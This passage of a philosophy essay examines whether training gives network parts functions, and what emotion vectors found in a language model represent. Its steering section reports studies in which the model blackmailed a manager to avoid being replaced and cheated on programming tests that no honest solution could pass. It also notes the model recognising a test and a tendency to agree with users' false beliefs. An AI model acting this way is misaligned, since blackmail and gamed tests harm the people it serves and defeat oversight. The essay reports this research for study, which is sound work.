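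|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Tone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Tone and light | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

The light gains only 0.0625. If it had accompanied the tone from the first trial, it would have gained 0.5 on that trial. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin found it in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that already feared a noise learned almost nothing about a light that later came on with it, while rats without the earlier training learned to fear the light. Rescorla and Wagner designed their rule largely to explain such results.

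A network with two weights, one for the tone and one for the light, behaves exactly the same way. Its output is the sum of the two weights when both cues are present. The slope for the light's weight is the negative of the error when the light is on and zero when it is off, so gradient training also gives the light a weight of 0.0625.

### The argument from parity

This suggests an argument that gradient training confers functions:

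1. Conditioning gives functions to the connections it forms in an animal.
2. Gradient training changes a network's connections by the same rule.
3. What makes conditioning confer functions is that it follows this rule, not that it happens in a brain.
4. So gradient training gives functions to a network's connections.

The second premise is true of Rescorla and Wagner's model but only roughly true of animals. If the shocks stop, the target becomes 0 and the rule lowers the tone's strength from 0.875 to about 0.44, then 0.22, and so on towards 0. That would undo the conditioning, but extinguished fear often returns, so rats must keep something that the model leaves out.

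The first and third premises are harder to defend together than separately. Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does. In such cases, Garson and Papineau trace the new connection's function to an evolved capacity, not to selection within the animal's lifetime. If they are right, a network that follows the same rule lacks the evolved capacity that gave the rat's connection its function.

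Shea's example of people adjusting to goggles that shift their vision is a better comparison, because the size and direction of each miss guide the next reach. In supervised learning, the kind of gradient training that gives the network the correct output for each input, the network also produces an output and then changes by an amount that depends on its error. Unlike the rat's shock, this feedback evaluates what the learner did. Shea counts learning of this kind as a source of functions regardless of how the learner evolved. So the argument from parity still holds, but it depends on the correction of performance and only slightly on the match between the two equations.

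### Pandas and the recruitment condition

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's account of learning to AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category for a given picture, and the program then uses the correct label to adjust the weights. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". Butlin argues that this meets Dretske's conditions, because the pattern correlates with a feature of the input, the network has learned to give a certain output when the pattern occurs, and it learned this partly because of the correlation.

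We can check the last point with some arithmetic. Suppose that the output should be 1 for pandas and −1 for everything else, and that all the weights start at 0. The error is then +1 for each panda and −1 for each other picture. A connection receives a push equal to the error whenever the unit it comes from is active, and no push otherwise. Imagine ten pictures of pandas and ten of other things, with two inner units:

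- Unit A is active for nine of the pandas and one of the other pictures. The pushes on its connection add up to 9 − 1 = 8.
- Unit B is active for five of the pandas and five of the other pictures. The pushes on its connection cancel out.

Unit A gains control of the answer and Unit B doesn't, because of what A's activity indicates. This seems to meet all of Dretske's conditions for A to have a function.

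Dretske's rat could already detect the light, and training only connected this state to the lever. In AlexNet, training also shapes the units that detect pandas. Pictures of pandas helped to form the panda pattern, so it also meets the formation condition. This is weak support for saying that the pattern has the function of detecting pandas, because rubbing forms a callus without giving it the function of detecting rubbing. The conditions that require a connection to persist because of its effects are harder to meet.

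### No rivals and no trials

One could object that training has nothing to select from, because natural selection acts on many organisms, while a training run has only one network with one set of weights.

Blocking answers part of this objection. The light's connection gains only 0.0625 because the tone's connection has already removed most of the error. So the connections in a network affect each other's chances of growing, which is the kind of competition that Garson and Papineau require. A network with one weight has no competition, but requiring it was probably too strict even in the rat's case.

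A more serious objection is that a selected-effects function is an effect that something has had, whereas training gives a weight a new value before that value has had any effect. According to Cappelen and Dever, training methods come down to making small changes and checking whether they "would have made the score lower or higher". When w moves from 0 to 0.5, it moves because a calculation showed that a higher weight would do better, and the value 0.5 hasn't yet produced anything. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, by contrast, the connection has actually produced the food that strengthens it.

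Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as artificial selection. On their view, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss, much as a trait gets its function from its contribution to fitness. They admit that mutations are random while training moves weights towards a lower loss, but they think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimising process creates a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

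This reply is too quick, because moving down a slope can't be enough to give something a function. A bead sinking slowly through honey in a bowl also moves in the direction that lowers it most steeply, and its motion follows nearly the same equation as w, but nobody thinks the bead has the function of reaching the bottom.

A better reply distinguishes how a weight reaches a value from why it stays there. Suppose w has reached 1 and is then pushed up to 1.2. The output is now too high, the error is −0.2, and the next two steps bring w back to 1.1 and then 1.05. Such disturbances are constant in real training, because each batch of examples pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. So if w stays near 1, that is partly because it actually took other values and they produced errors. Even in the short example, the connection had a positive weight for two steps before w reached 0.875,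 and training would have reversed this if it had made the output too high. Butlin similarly describes training as preserving the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones.

But the bead also returns to the bottom if someone knocks it, so we still need to say how the network differs from the bead. Butlin lists what a process of learning or selection must include if it is to create functions:

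- a system with features that can persist or change
- an environment
- inputs from the environment to the system
- outputs that affect the environment
- feedback from the environment that determines which features persist

The bead receives no inputs and gives no outputs, so nothing evaluates what it does. It also fails Shea's requirement that outcomes be robust across different inputs. The one-weight network is useful for explaining the rule, but it probably has no function on Shea's account because it responds to only one kind of input. AlexNet can have one, since it must find pandas in many kinds of pictures.

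### Evolution by small mutations

There is also a mathematical reply to the objection about slopes. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compare gradient training with a simple kind of evolution that calculates no slopes:

1. Start with one network and measure its loss.
2. Change every weight by a small random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.
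3. Measure the loss again. If it has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen by an amount ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful changes. In our example with w at 0 and β at 10, a mutation of +0.01 always survives, because it lowers the loss. A mutation of −0.01 raises the loss by about 0.01 and survives about 90 per cent of the time, so w tends to drift upwards.

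Whitelam and colleagues prove that, in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, the weights follow the slope of the loss with some random noise added. If σ² is the variance of the mutations, the average over many runs is the same as gradient training with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the procedure never accepts a harmful mutation, the result is a variant of gradient training whose step size does not depend on how steep the slope is. In simulations with shallow and deep networks, the correspondence holds approximately for mutations of ordinary size.

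This helps answer the complaint that a training run contains only one network. The mutation procedure also has only one network at a time, and each mutation survives or disappears largely because of the loss it produced when tried, which looks like differential retention. Whitelam and colleagues point out that their result needs no population.

This result helps less with the complaint that gradient training tries nothing out. On a historical theory, functions depend on why something is there, and two processes can produce the same result for different reasons. An engineer might calculate a wing shape that natural selection also produced in birds, but the two wings would still owe their functions to different histories. The mathematics also applies to the bead, since Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from earlier work showing that randomly proposed small moves can reproduce the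 motion of a particle under a force. So the equation doesn't settle whether training gives parts of a network functions, and the better answer to the objection is still that training corrects weights for errors they have contributed to.

The correspondence also covers only the simplest kind of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes in which populations of networks communicate, or the pattern of connections mutates, don't reduce to simple gradient training. Gradient training may therefore lack features of natural selection that matter for other purposes, such as explaining how new kinds of organ arise.

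### Functions without goals

In reinforcement learning the network does try things out. It chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did. It isn't given the correct action. This is close to the rat's trial and error, the kind of learning that most clearly confers functions, so the objection about slopes has much less force here. Gradient training may still adjust the network, but it does so in response to the results of the network's actions.

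Butlin illustrates the difference with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates the value Q of each action a in each situation s, meaning the total reward it can expect afterwards. After each action it moves its estimate by a fraction of this quantity:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that one move earns nothing but leads to a second move that earns 1 point and ends the game. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all the estimates start at 0. After one game the estimate for the second move is 0.5. In the next game the estimate for the first move rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because it leads to a move that now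 has a positive estimate.

Butlin holds that a network has goals, and is an agent, only if it learned to produce outputs for the sake of later rewards. AlexNet can't learn to do this, because the label it gives to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. But its parts still have functions, since a part's function is whatever activity caused training to stabilise it. On Butlin's view, AlexNet's panda detector is like a heart, which has a function but no goals.

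If Butlin is right, we can ask whether a state inside a network has a function without first deciding whether the network is an agent. This matters for emotions because fear usually belongs to a creature with goals, but the teleosemantic account of what fear represents requires only that the state has a function and that something uses it.

Language models combine the two kinds of training. In pre-training, a model predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, and the training program corrects it by comparing its prediction with the actual word. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, so he denies that models with only this training are agents. After pre-training, developers often fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that people judge to be good.

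Some philosophers think pre-training and fine-tuning create different functions. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), pre-training stabilises only a disposition to continue a text in a statistically probable way. If a false sentence were a likely continuation, pre-training would not select against it. But fine-tuning tends to eliminate false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent.

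This seems right about the outputs of the whole model, but a part can have a more specific function than the whole. Natural selection favours reproduction, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that representing the world could be a means of predicting the next word. A model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if some of its states tracked the physics. If training preserved those states because they tracked the physics, then doing so would be their function, even in a model with no fine-tuning.

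### Whose function is it?

Engineers choose the loss and the training examples, so a sceptic can say that a trained network has only the functions its designers gave it, and that such functions can't explain where content originally comes from.

But people's intentions often lie behind the feedback animals receive too. The experimenter wants the rat to press the lever, and breeders wanted dogs that could follow a badger into its burrow. The rat's connection persists because pressing brought food, and the dogs have short legs because short-legged dogs got to breed. The intentions explain why there was food or a chance to breed, but the functions don't consist in those intentions.

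Lucie's case shows how the two sources of function, the programmers' intentions and the training history, can conflict. SmartCredit's programmers wanted it to measure creditworthiness. They trained it on millions of old cases by comparing its output with the score a human assessor had given each person. If the assessors were unfairly harsh on people from a certain district, a unit that detected the district would lower the loss, and training would strengthen its connections. On the historical account, the unit would then have the function of responding to that district, even though it is a flaw by the programmers' standard. Its function therefore doesn't come from what the programmers wanted.

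The programmers also did not know which unit would do what. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that the features inside a language model are not "explicitly programmed" but emerge from training the model to predict text. It also reports an argument that training stabilises the functions of a model's internal states well enough for us to call them representations. If a programmer had instead seen that w should be 1 and typed it in, the weight would have that value because somebody believed it was right, and any function it had would come from the programmer.

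Cappelen and Dever also look for content outside the designers' heads. They think that what an AI system's states mean depends on its history and surroundings, and that existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on human beings. For some purposes they appeal to the causal history of a system such as SmartCredit. For predication, which is applying a property to something, as in calling a particular person high risk, they propose a theory based on functions.

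In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that the main theories, including teleosemantics, assume at some point that the system is already organised to use them, and gives Dretske's learning period as an example. Wu grants that training can produce "statistical encodings", states that compress the regularities in the data. But on Wu's account, a representation in the stronger sense must guide what the system does in a way that depends on what the state is about, and the system's own organisation must make a failure of the state count as a failure.

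Gradient training seems to meet this last requirement poorly. The training program calculates the error and changes the weights, and the network itself may have nothing that registers a mistake. A rat's brain, by contrast, has a dopamine system that responds when food fails to arrive.

However, natural selection doesn't meet Wu's requirement either. Nothing inside a frog registers that its tongue is failing to promote survival, but the tongue still has a function. So the requirement is not a reason to deny functions to the parts of a network, though it may be a reason to ask for more than functions before we speak of representation. Explaining functions doesn't presuppose representation, since hearts had functions before anything represented anything. We make the assumption that worries Wu only when we say that a state with a function also has content, and a teleosemanticist then needs to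 identify a part of the network that uses the state.

### Parts that are only by-products

A trained network probably contains many things that have no function, like the noise a heart makes. Suppose a unit is never active during training. The gradient for its outgoing weights is then always zero, so they keep their random initial values. After training, an unusual input might activate the unit and change the network's answer. This effect would not be the unit's function, because it played no part in explaining why the weights have those values.

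The idle unit's weights and a useful weight may both have stopped changing by the end of training. We can distinguish them by changing each a little and continuing to train. Training would push the useful weight back, as it did when w went from 1.2 to 1.1, and would leave the idle ones where we put them. The test is imperfect because, on a historical theory, a weight's function depends on whether such corrections actually happened. But if the weight's role in the network has not changed much, what training would do now is good evidence of what it did before.

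States that are active during training are harder to classify. Researchers often look for them with a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. A probe predicted from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

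This doesn't yet show that the model keeps track of the board. Its activity may merely record the list of moves, and the probe may have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from them. The information about the board would then be like what a doctor learns about a heart's condition by listening to it. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activity that the probe was reading so that it corresponded to a different position. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which suggests that the model uses these states to decide which moves are legal.

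A probe alone is therefore weak evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that being able to decode information from a state does not show that the model uses it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations between their activity and whatever property a researcher is looking for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many apparent similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared.

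Evidence that a network uses a state is better, but using a state for something doesn't make that its function, as the example of the musicians' deafness showed. We can close most of this gap for Othello-GPT because we know what training rewarded. Training corrected the model when it predicted the wrong moves, and a model that loses track of the board predicts worse. If removing the board states raises the error on the kind of games the model saw in training, the weights behind those states most likely persisted because they reduced that error. It's much harder to say which errors a given state helped a large language model avoid, because its training text covers almost everything.

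Given these cases, the bank should probably also tell Lucie that one neuron's output may well have no function we could describe on its own, and that the function may belong to a large group of connections. Garson and Papineau allow for this in brains, and the panda pattern in AlexNet may involve many units. Landau and Keren therefore recommend finding out which components of a network work together in a task before asking what any of them represents. So the bank may be right about the neuron but wrong that nothing smaller than the whole network has a meaning.

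### After training stops

Developers often stop changing a network's weights before they release it. Some people may feel that a network that can no longer learn has no standards to meet. Buckner's theory gives this feeling some support, because it bases content on future corrections and a frozen network will have none.

Theories that base functions on history don't have this problem. A mule's heart has the function of pumping blood even though mules hardly ever have offspring and their hearts therefore make almost no difference to further selection. On Butlin's similar account of agency, a network gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after learning stops because that history still explains its outputs. The same reasoning applies to the functions of its parts, so a frozen network can still be wrong even though training can no longer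 correct it.

A company may train a network once and then run copies of it on thousands of computers that took no part in the training. If training gave functions to parts of the original, the copies can inherit them. A newborn's heart has never pumped blood for an ancestor, but it has its function because it descends by copying from hearts that did. Likewise, each copy of the network has its weights because the original's weights lowered the loss.

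A network trained to imitate another's outputs is not a copy in this sense. Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to behave exactly like a reinforcement learning agent, and denies that it is an agent. Its parts would presumably have functions, but these would come from its own training, which corrected it for failing to match the agent, not for failing to earn rewards.

The most awkward case for a historical theory is a network whose weights came to match those of a trained network by chance. It would give the same answers, but on the theory none of its parts would have a function. Donald Davidson raised the same difficulty about people by imagining Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Landau and Keren favour Shea's response, on which Swampman's states would begin to acquire content once he had learned from his surroundings.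 On that view, the states of a chance network with frozen weights would never acquire content. An engineer could find no difference between the chance network and the trained one, and many people will find it hard to accept that only one has parts with functions. But any theory that explains functions by history has this consequence, and anyone who accepts it for Swampman has no new reason to reject it for a network.

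## What emotion-related states in language models would represent

If training does give functions to states inside a network, what would those states represent? The best-studied examples come from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity in the model that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "afraid". On the theories we have considered, a person's fear represents danger, but the "afraid" pattern may not, because training may have preserved it for some other reason.

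### Finding an emotion vector

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, or vector. We can picture a vector as an arrow, and researchers can measure how far the network's activity at a token points along any arrow they choose. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained an arrow for each emotion in four steps:

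1. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
2. They recorded the network's activity on these stories from the 50th token onwards and averaged it.
3. They subtracted the average activity across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

A hypothetical network whose activity at each token is only two numbers can illustrate the subtraction. If the fear stories average (5, 2) and the average across all the emotions is (3, 2), then the "afraid" vector is (2, 0). Its second number is zero because the fear stories differ from the overall average only in the first.

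The method picks out what stories about frightened characters have in common. Such characters are usually in danger, and writers describe them with words associated with fear, so the vector could correspond to fear, danger or that vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar directions. For example, Zhao and colleagues found representations of users' emotional states, and Wang and colleagues traced some of the individual units behind emotional expression.

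### What sets the vectors off

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the vectors on a large collection of other text, and each was most active on passages that showed the corresponding emotion. They then wrote messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. One message, in which a user says someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead, activated the "afraid" vector.

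In a more revealing test, a user cheerfully says that Tylenol has taken their pain away and asks for help getting more. Only the dose in the message changed, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. With the higher dose, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers, even while the network was still processing the user's message. So the vector doesn't simply respond to frightened words. But the difference was largest at the last token before the reply, so the activity may partly help produce a worried answer.

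Other tests also show that the vectors track more than vocabulary. When a user denies feeling an emotion, its vector still responds to the emotion word in the early layers, but this activity drops almost to zero by the late layers.

All these tests show correlations, which do not settle what a state represents. For example, a cell in the visual system that responds to edges carries information about edges in the image, object boundaries and surface texture, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*.

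### Strengthening and weakening the vectors

To test whether the network uses the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector to its activity or subtracted one, a method called steering. Li and colleagues had also changed Othello-GPT's activity directly.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the network processed an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another experiment, the model played Alex, an AI assistant that learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the manager in charge, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed too many signs of recognising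 the test. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the typical size of the network's activity, raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting it reduced the rate to zero.

The "desperate" vector also affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5 per cent when the researchers strongly subtracted the vector to about 70 per cent when they strongly added it. They say less about steering with "afraid", but it made replies harsher on a test of how the model handles users' doubtful claims.

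These results are good evidence that the rest of the network uses the vectors, but weaker evidence about the vectors' function, which depends on what the patterns did during training. Steering may also produce combinations of activity that never occurred in training. However, in earlier runs without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail. This suggests that the vector matters in normal operation too, although the sample was small, with six versions and fifty runs of each.

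None of this shows that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so. They call the patterns "functional emotions" because the patterns affect the model's behaviour as emotions affect a person's. A state without any feeling could change the model's choices in the same way.

### Three readings of the "afraid" vector

There are at least three things that the "afraid" vector might represent:

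- The text reading: frightened text comes next.
- The character reading: a character in the text is in danger.
- The system reading: the system itself is in danger.

"Character" here includes the user and the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel, with the model as its author. The three readings differ on when activity along the vector would be a mistake, as some invented cases show.

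| The vector is active while the network processes | Text reading | Character reading | System reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a man fleeing from a rope that he takes for a snake | Accurate | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A cheerful picnic scene, just before a flood that nobody expects | Mistaken | Accurate | Mistaken |
| A soup recipe, while engineers prepare to delete the only copy of the network | Mistaken | Mistaken | Accurate |

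The experiments count against the system reading. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since the vectors were much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

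A person's fear can mean "danger to me" because it occurs in that person. The "afraid" vector can't get that meaning in the same way, because it is active for users and fictional characters as well as for the assistant. Even when the assistant is speaking, danger to the assistant is not the same as danger to the network. Alex faced replacement only in emails the researchers had written, so a state that represented a threat to Alex would be accurate within that story, although nothing threatened the computers running the network.

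Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that there is a vector for the assistant that they failed to find. They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid or didn't express what they felt. Depending on the type of dialogue, it identified the right emotion out of fifteen in 39 to 83 per cent of new cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. The network might still recover a speaker's emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

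The cheating results create a problem for a narrow version of the text reading. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, but the text in the example the researchers give shows no sign of desperation. If the vector represented only that desperate wording comes next, we would expect it to affect mainly the wording. We can broaden the reading so that the vector represents text of the kind a desperate person would produce, including what the person does. But that is very close to saying that the vector represents the speaker as desperate.

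For fear, this suggests a fourth reading, that a character is afraid. It differs from the character reading in the story of the rope, where the man is afraid but in no danger. A state with this content would not be fear, because someone who reads about the man and thinks "he is afraid" represents his fear without being afraid.

### What predicting human text could select for

Language models are first trained to predict human text, a stage called pre-training. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that training pushes models to act like characters with human-like traits, so it may be natural for them to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. The paper itself explains that a model will predict people's words better if it tracks their emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently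 from a satisfied one.

This stage of training rewards a lower loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story reads "He heard the window break, and his hands began to", and the next word is "shake". If activity along the "afraid" vector raises the probability of "shake" from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92. But if the next word is "clap", and the activity lowers its probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss rises by the same amount. With these numbers, the activity lowers the average loss only if frightened text follows more than half the time. Whether the man is in danger affects the loss only by changing which words follow.

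This supports the text reading over the character reading, but the "afraid" vector helps to predict many different words, such as "shake", "run" and "whisper", and the link between them is a frightened person. Price argued similarly that human fear represents threats in general, since running, hiding and lashing out all serve to avoid injury. Likewise, training on Othello games rewarded only the prediction of moves, but the resulting states are naturally described as representing the board. So pre-training best supports the content that a character is afraid.

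Pre-training gives no support to the view that these states represent how things are going for the system itself. Nothing that happened to the computers used for training affected which word came next in a novel written years earlier. A state that tracked danger to the system would not have lowered the loss, so pre-training would not have selected for it.

### Whether such states are about the world

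Pre-training corrects a model only for predicting the wrong word, so one might doubt that a state learned this way could represent anyone's actual fear.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss the general form of this doubt. Stevan Harnad had argued in 1990 that a computer program manipulating symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to other words. The vectors in a language model seem to be in the same position, since they come from text and lead to more text. The published version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics for an internal state to refer to something in the world:

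1. The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it through a chain of other people. A model trained on what people write adds a link to that chain. The same would hold for fear, since much of the writing about it results from people being frightened.

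The second condition is harder to meet. Predicting the next token concerns only text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this function is enough. Writing on the Brains Blog in 2026, they tentatively suggest that prediction alone may suffice in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move. Fear is different because a writer can describe terror convincingly when nobody was afraid. A model that tracked only what texts say about fear would predict just as well as one that tracked real fear.

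Resemblance to human emotions does not establish what a model's emotion vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors differ mainly in pleasantness and intensity, as human emotions do in psychological studies. For 45 emotions, the correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers find this structure unsurprising, because even a simple analysis of the emotion words might show it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that matching structures can't be sufficient for reference, since it is too easy to find some match between two sets of things.

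Richer data would not be enough either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. Its states would be connected to sights and movements as well as words, but it would still have learned only to continue recordings. If a "fear" state arose in it, training would have preserved that state because it helped predict what frightened people do next.

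### Example answers and rewards

After pre-training, developers train the model to behave as an assistant. One method still trains it to predict tokens, but in example answers that the developers approve of. A good answer to the cheerful user who took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol urges them to get medical help. The answer doesn't express fear and the user isn't afraid, but a state that responded to the danger would still help to predict the answer. This stage could therefore select the "afraid" vector for the character reading, or more exactly for responding to danger to the user.

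The other method is reinforcement learning. In the version that uses human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to a prompt. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Because raters often have instructions to prefer truthful answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training gives the model's states functions that depend on how the world is. On their view, a model trained this way misrepresents the world when it gives a false answer.

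One reason for doubt, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention, is that this stage seems to train models "to tell people what they want to hear". If the raters prefer a comforting falsehood, training will reward it. The bank's network SmartCredit had the same problem, because its training compared its scores with an assessor's judgement, not with whether people repaid their loans. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "loving" vector made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and raters could easily reward some of that warmth.

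The doubt is reasonable, but it applies to some rewards more than others. Suppose raters prefer a warning about the overdose because they know that 8,000 milligrams can kill. Then the danger explains the reward, and the raters only deliver it, as an experimenter delivers food to a rat. Now suppose nervous raters reward alarmed answers about air travel, which is safer than driving. Danger does not explain that reward, so training would select the vector for responding to what raters fear. The same vector could receive both kinds of feedback.

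Reinforcement learning can use a program instead of human judgement to check whether a model completed a task on a computer. Sofroniew and colleagues examined records of such tasks and found the "panicked" vector active when an interface had stopped working or the data seemed contradictory. In one case, the model had counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20, and it recounted. If this activity prompted recounting, and recounting led to more correct answers, training could have preserved the activity because it detected that something had gone wrong with the task.

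This is the closest that any stage comes to the system reading, but failing a task does not endanger the system in the ordinary sense. The system reading would need episodes in which something threatened the network, the "afraid" vector helped it escape, and the escape strengthened the vector. None of the examples that Sofroniew and colleagues describe is such an episode. Their records also do not show that the "panicked" vector caused the recount or affected the reward. They chose these examples because they were interesting, and most of the vectors' activity in the records came from role-play or from emotional material in the prompts.

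Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model can acquire a temporary function from examples in a prompt, such as ten messages labelled "dangerous" or "safe" followed by one to label. They cite research suggesting that the network processes such examples in a way equivalent to a step of gradient training. But the model gets no feedback on its own answers, and its weights stay the same. We concluded that an animal's state gains its function through feedback on the state's effects. By that standard, the model is probably just using functions it already has.

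### Is the content borrowed from human writers?

In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning in a language model comes only from the people who write the text, set the training targets and interpret the output. On this view, the "afraid" vector is about fear only in the way the word "fear" in a printed book is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière had already addressed this kind of objection in 2023 by separating how a state gets its meaning from whether it has any meaning of its own. People get most of their thoughts about uranium from others, but those thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them. The distinction is correct but limited. The word in the book means fear because English speakers use it that way, whereas nobody decided what the "afraid" vector should do, and it would affect the rest of the network in the same way even if nobody read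 the output.

Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, compares a language model to a controller that keeps a machine at a steady setting. Engineers adjust such controllers until they work, but few people would say the controllers represent anything in their own right. If engineers calculate the settings, a teleosemanticist can say that the controller's function comes from the engineers' intentions. If a controller adjusts its own settings by trial and error, the teleosemanticist should accept that its parts have simple functions, although these may not be enough for representation.

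The comparison with uranium is less helpful for emotions than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. People can correct what they have heard from others through their own experience. A passenger who grew up with stories of plane crashes may become less afraid after twenty safe flights. During pre-training, only more text can correct the model. If people write frightened text about flying, the "afraid" vector will become active for flights, and training will reinforce this however safe flying is. This is accurate if the vector represents that a character is afraid, but if it represents danger to the character, it is a mistake that pre-training can't correct. So even if the content that comes from pre-training belongs to the network, it depends on human writers in a way that a person's own fear does not.

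Some critics reject the debate itself. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference to the world achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference would allow a model's states to be wrong about the world, which this inquiry requires. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that any theory of grounding turns it into a description, and that language can't produce grounding itself. Describing grounding doesn't bring it about, but we can still use a description to identify correctly which systems are grounded, just as we can use a description of digestion to identify which animals digest grass.

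The objection about borrowing assumes that the model's content matches ours, but Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that training under such unusual conditions produced contents that don't match human concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues began with English emotion words, so their method would find the nearest match to "desperate" whether or not the network's distinctions match ours. For example, the "desperate" vector was active when the model had used up much of the text it could produce in a session. The vector may represent desperation or something broader, such as a goal becoming hard to reach with the means available.

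### Is later training recalibration?

If pre-training selects the "afraid" vector for responding to frightened characters and later training selects it for responding to danger to users, the vector gains a second content. Prinz called this recalibration when it happens to an emotion, as when anger comes to represent infidelity as well as offence. In a network, the new calibration file would be learned connections that activate the existing vector.

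In Prinz's account, the old content remains, and this seems true of the emotion vectors too. Sofroniew and colleagues derived them from stories that the finished model wrote, so the model still uses them for characters in fiction. If the vectors have both contents, their activity on the cheerful overdose message would correctly represent the user as in danger and wrongly represent the user as afraid. Similarly, the jealous wife's anger was accurate as anger but mistaken as jealousy.

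However, much of later training may only give the model a new character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active, and vectors such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active, just before the assistant's replies. The change was similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90). For example, when a user asked how the assistant felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, the trained model's "brooding" vector became strongly active and the model called obsolescence unsettling. If the vector represents that the speaker is brooding, it has the same content as before, and training has made the assistant a gloomier character. The reply is also not good evidence of feeling, because training shaped how the assistant talks about itself.

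The researchers used the same vectors for both models and assumed that the vectors kept their meaning. They measured when the vectors were active, so they could not detect a change in what the vectors represented.

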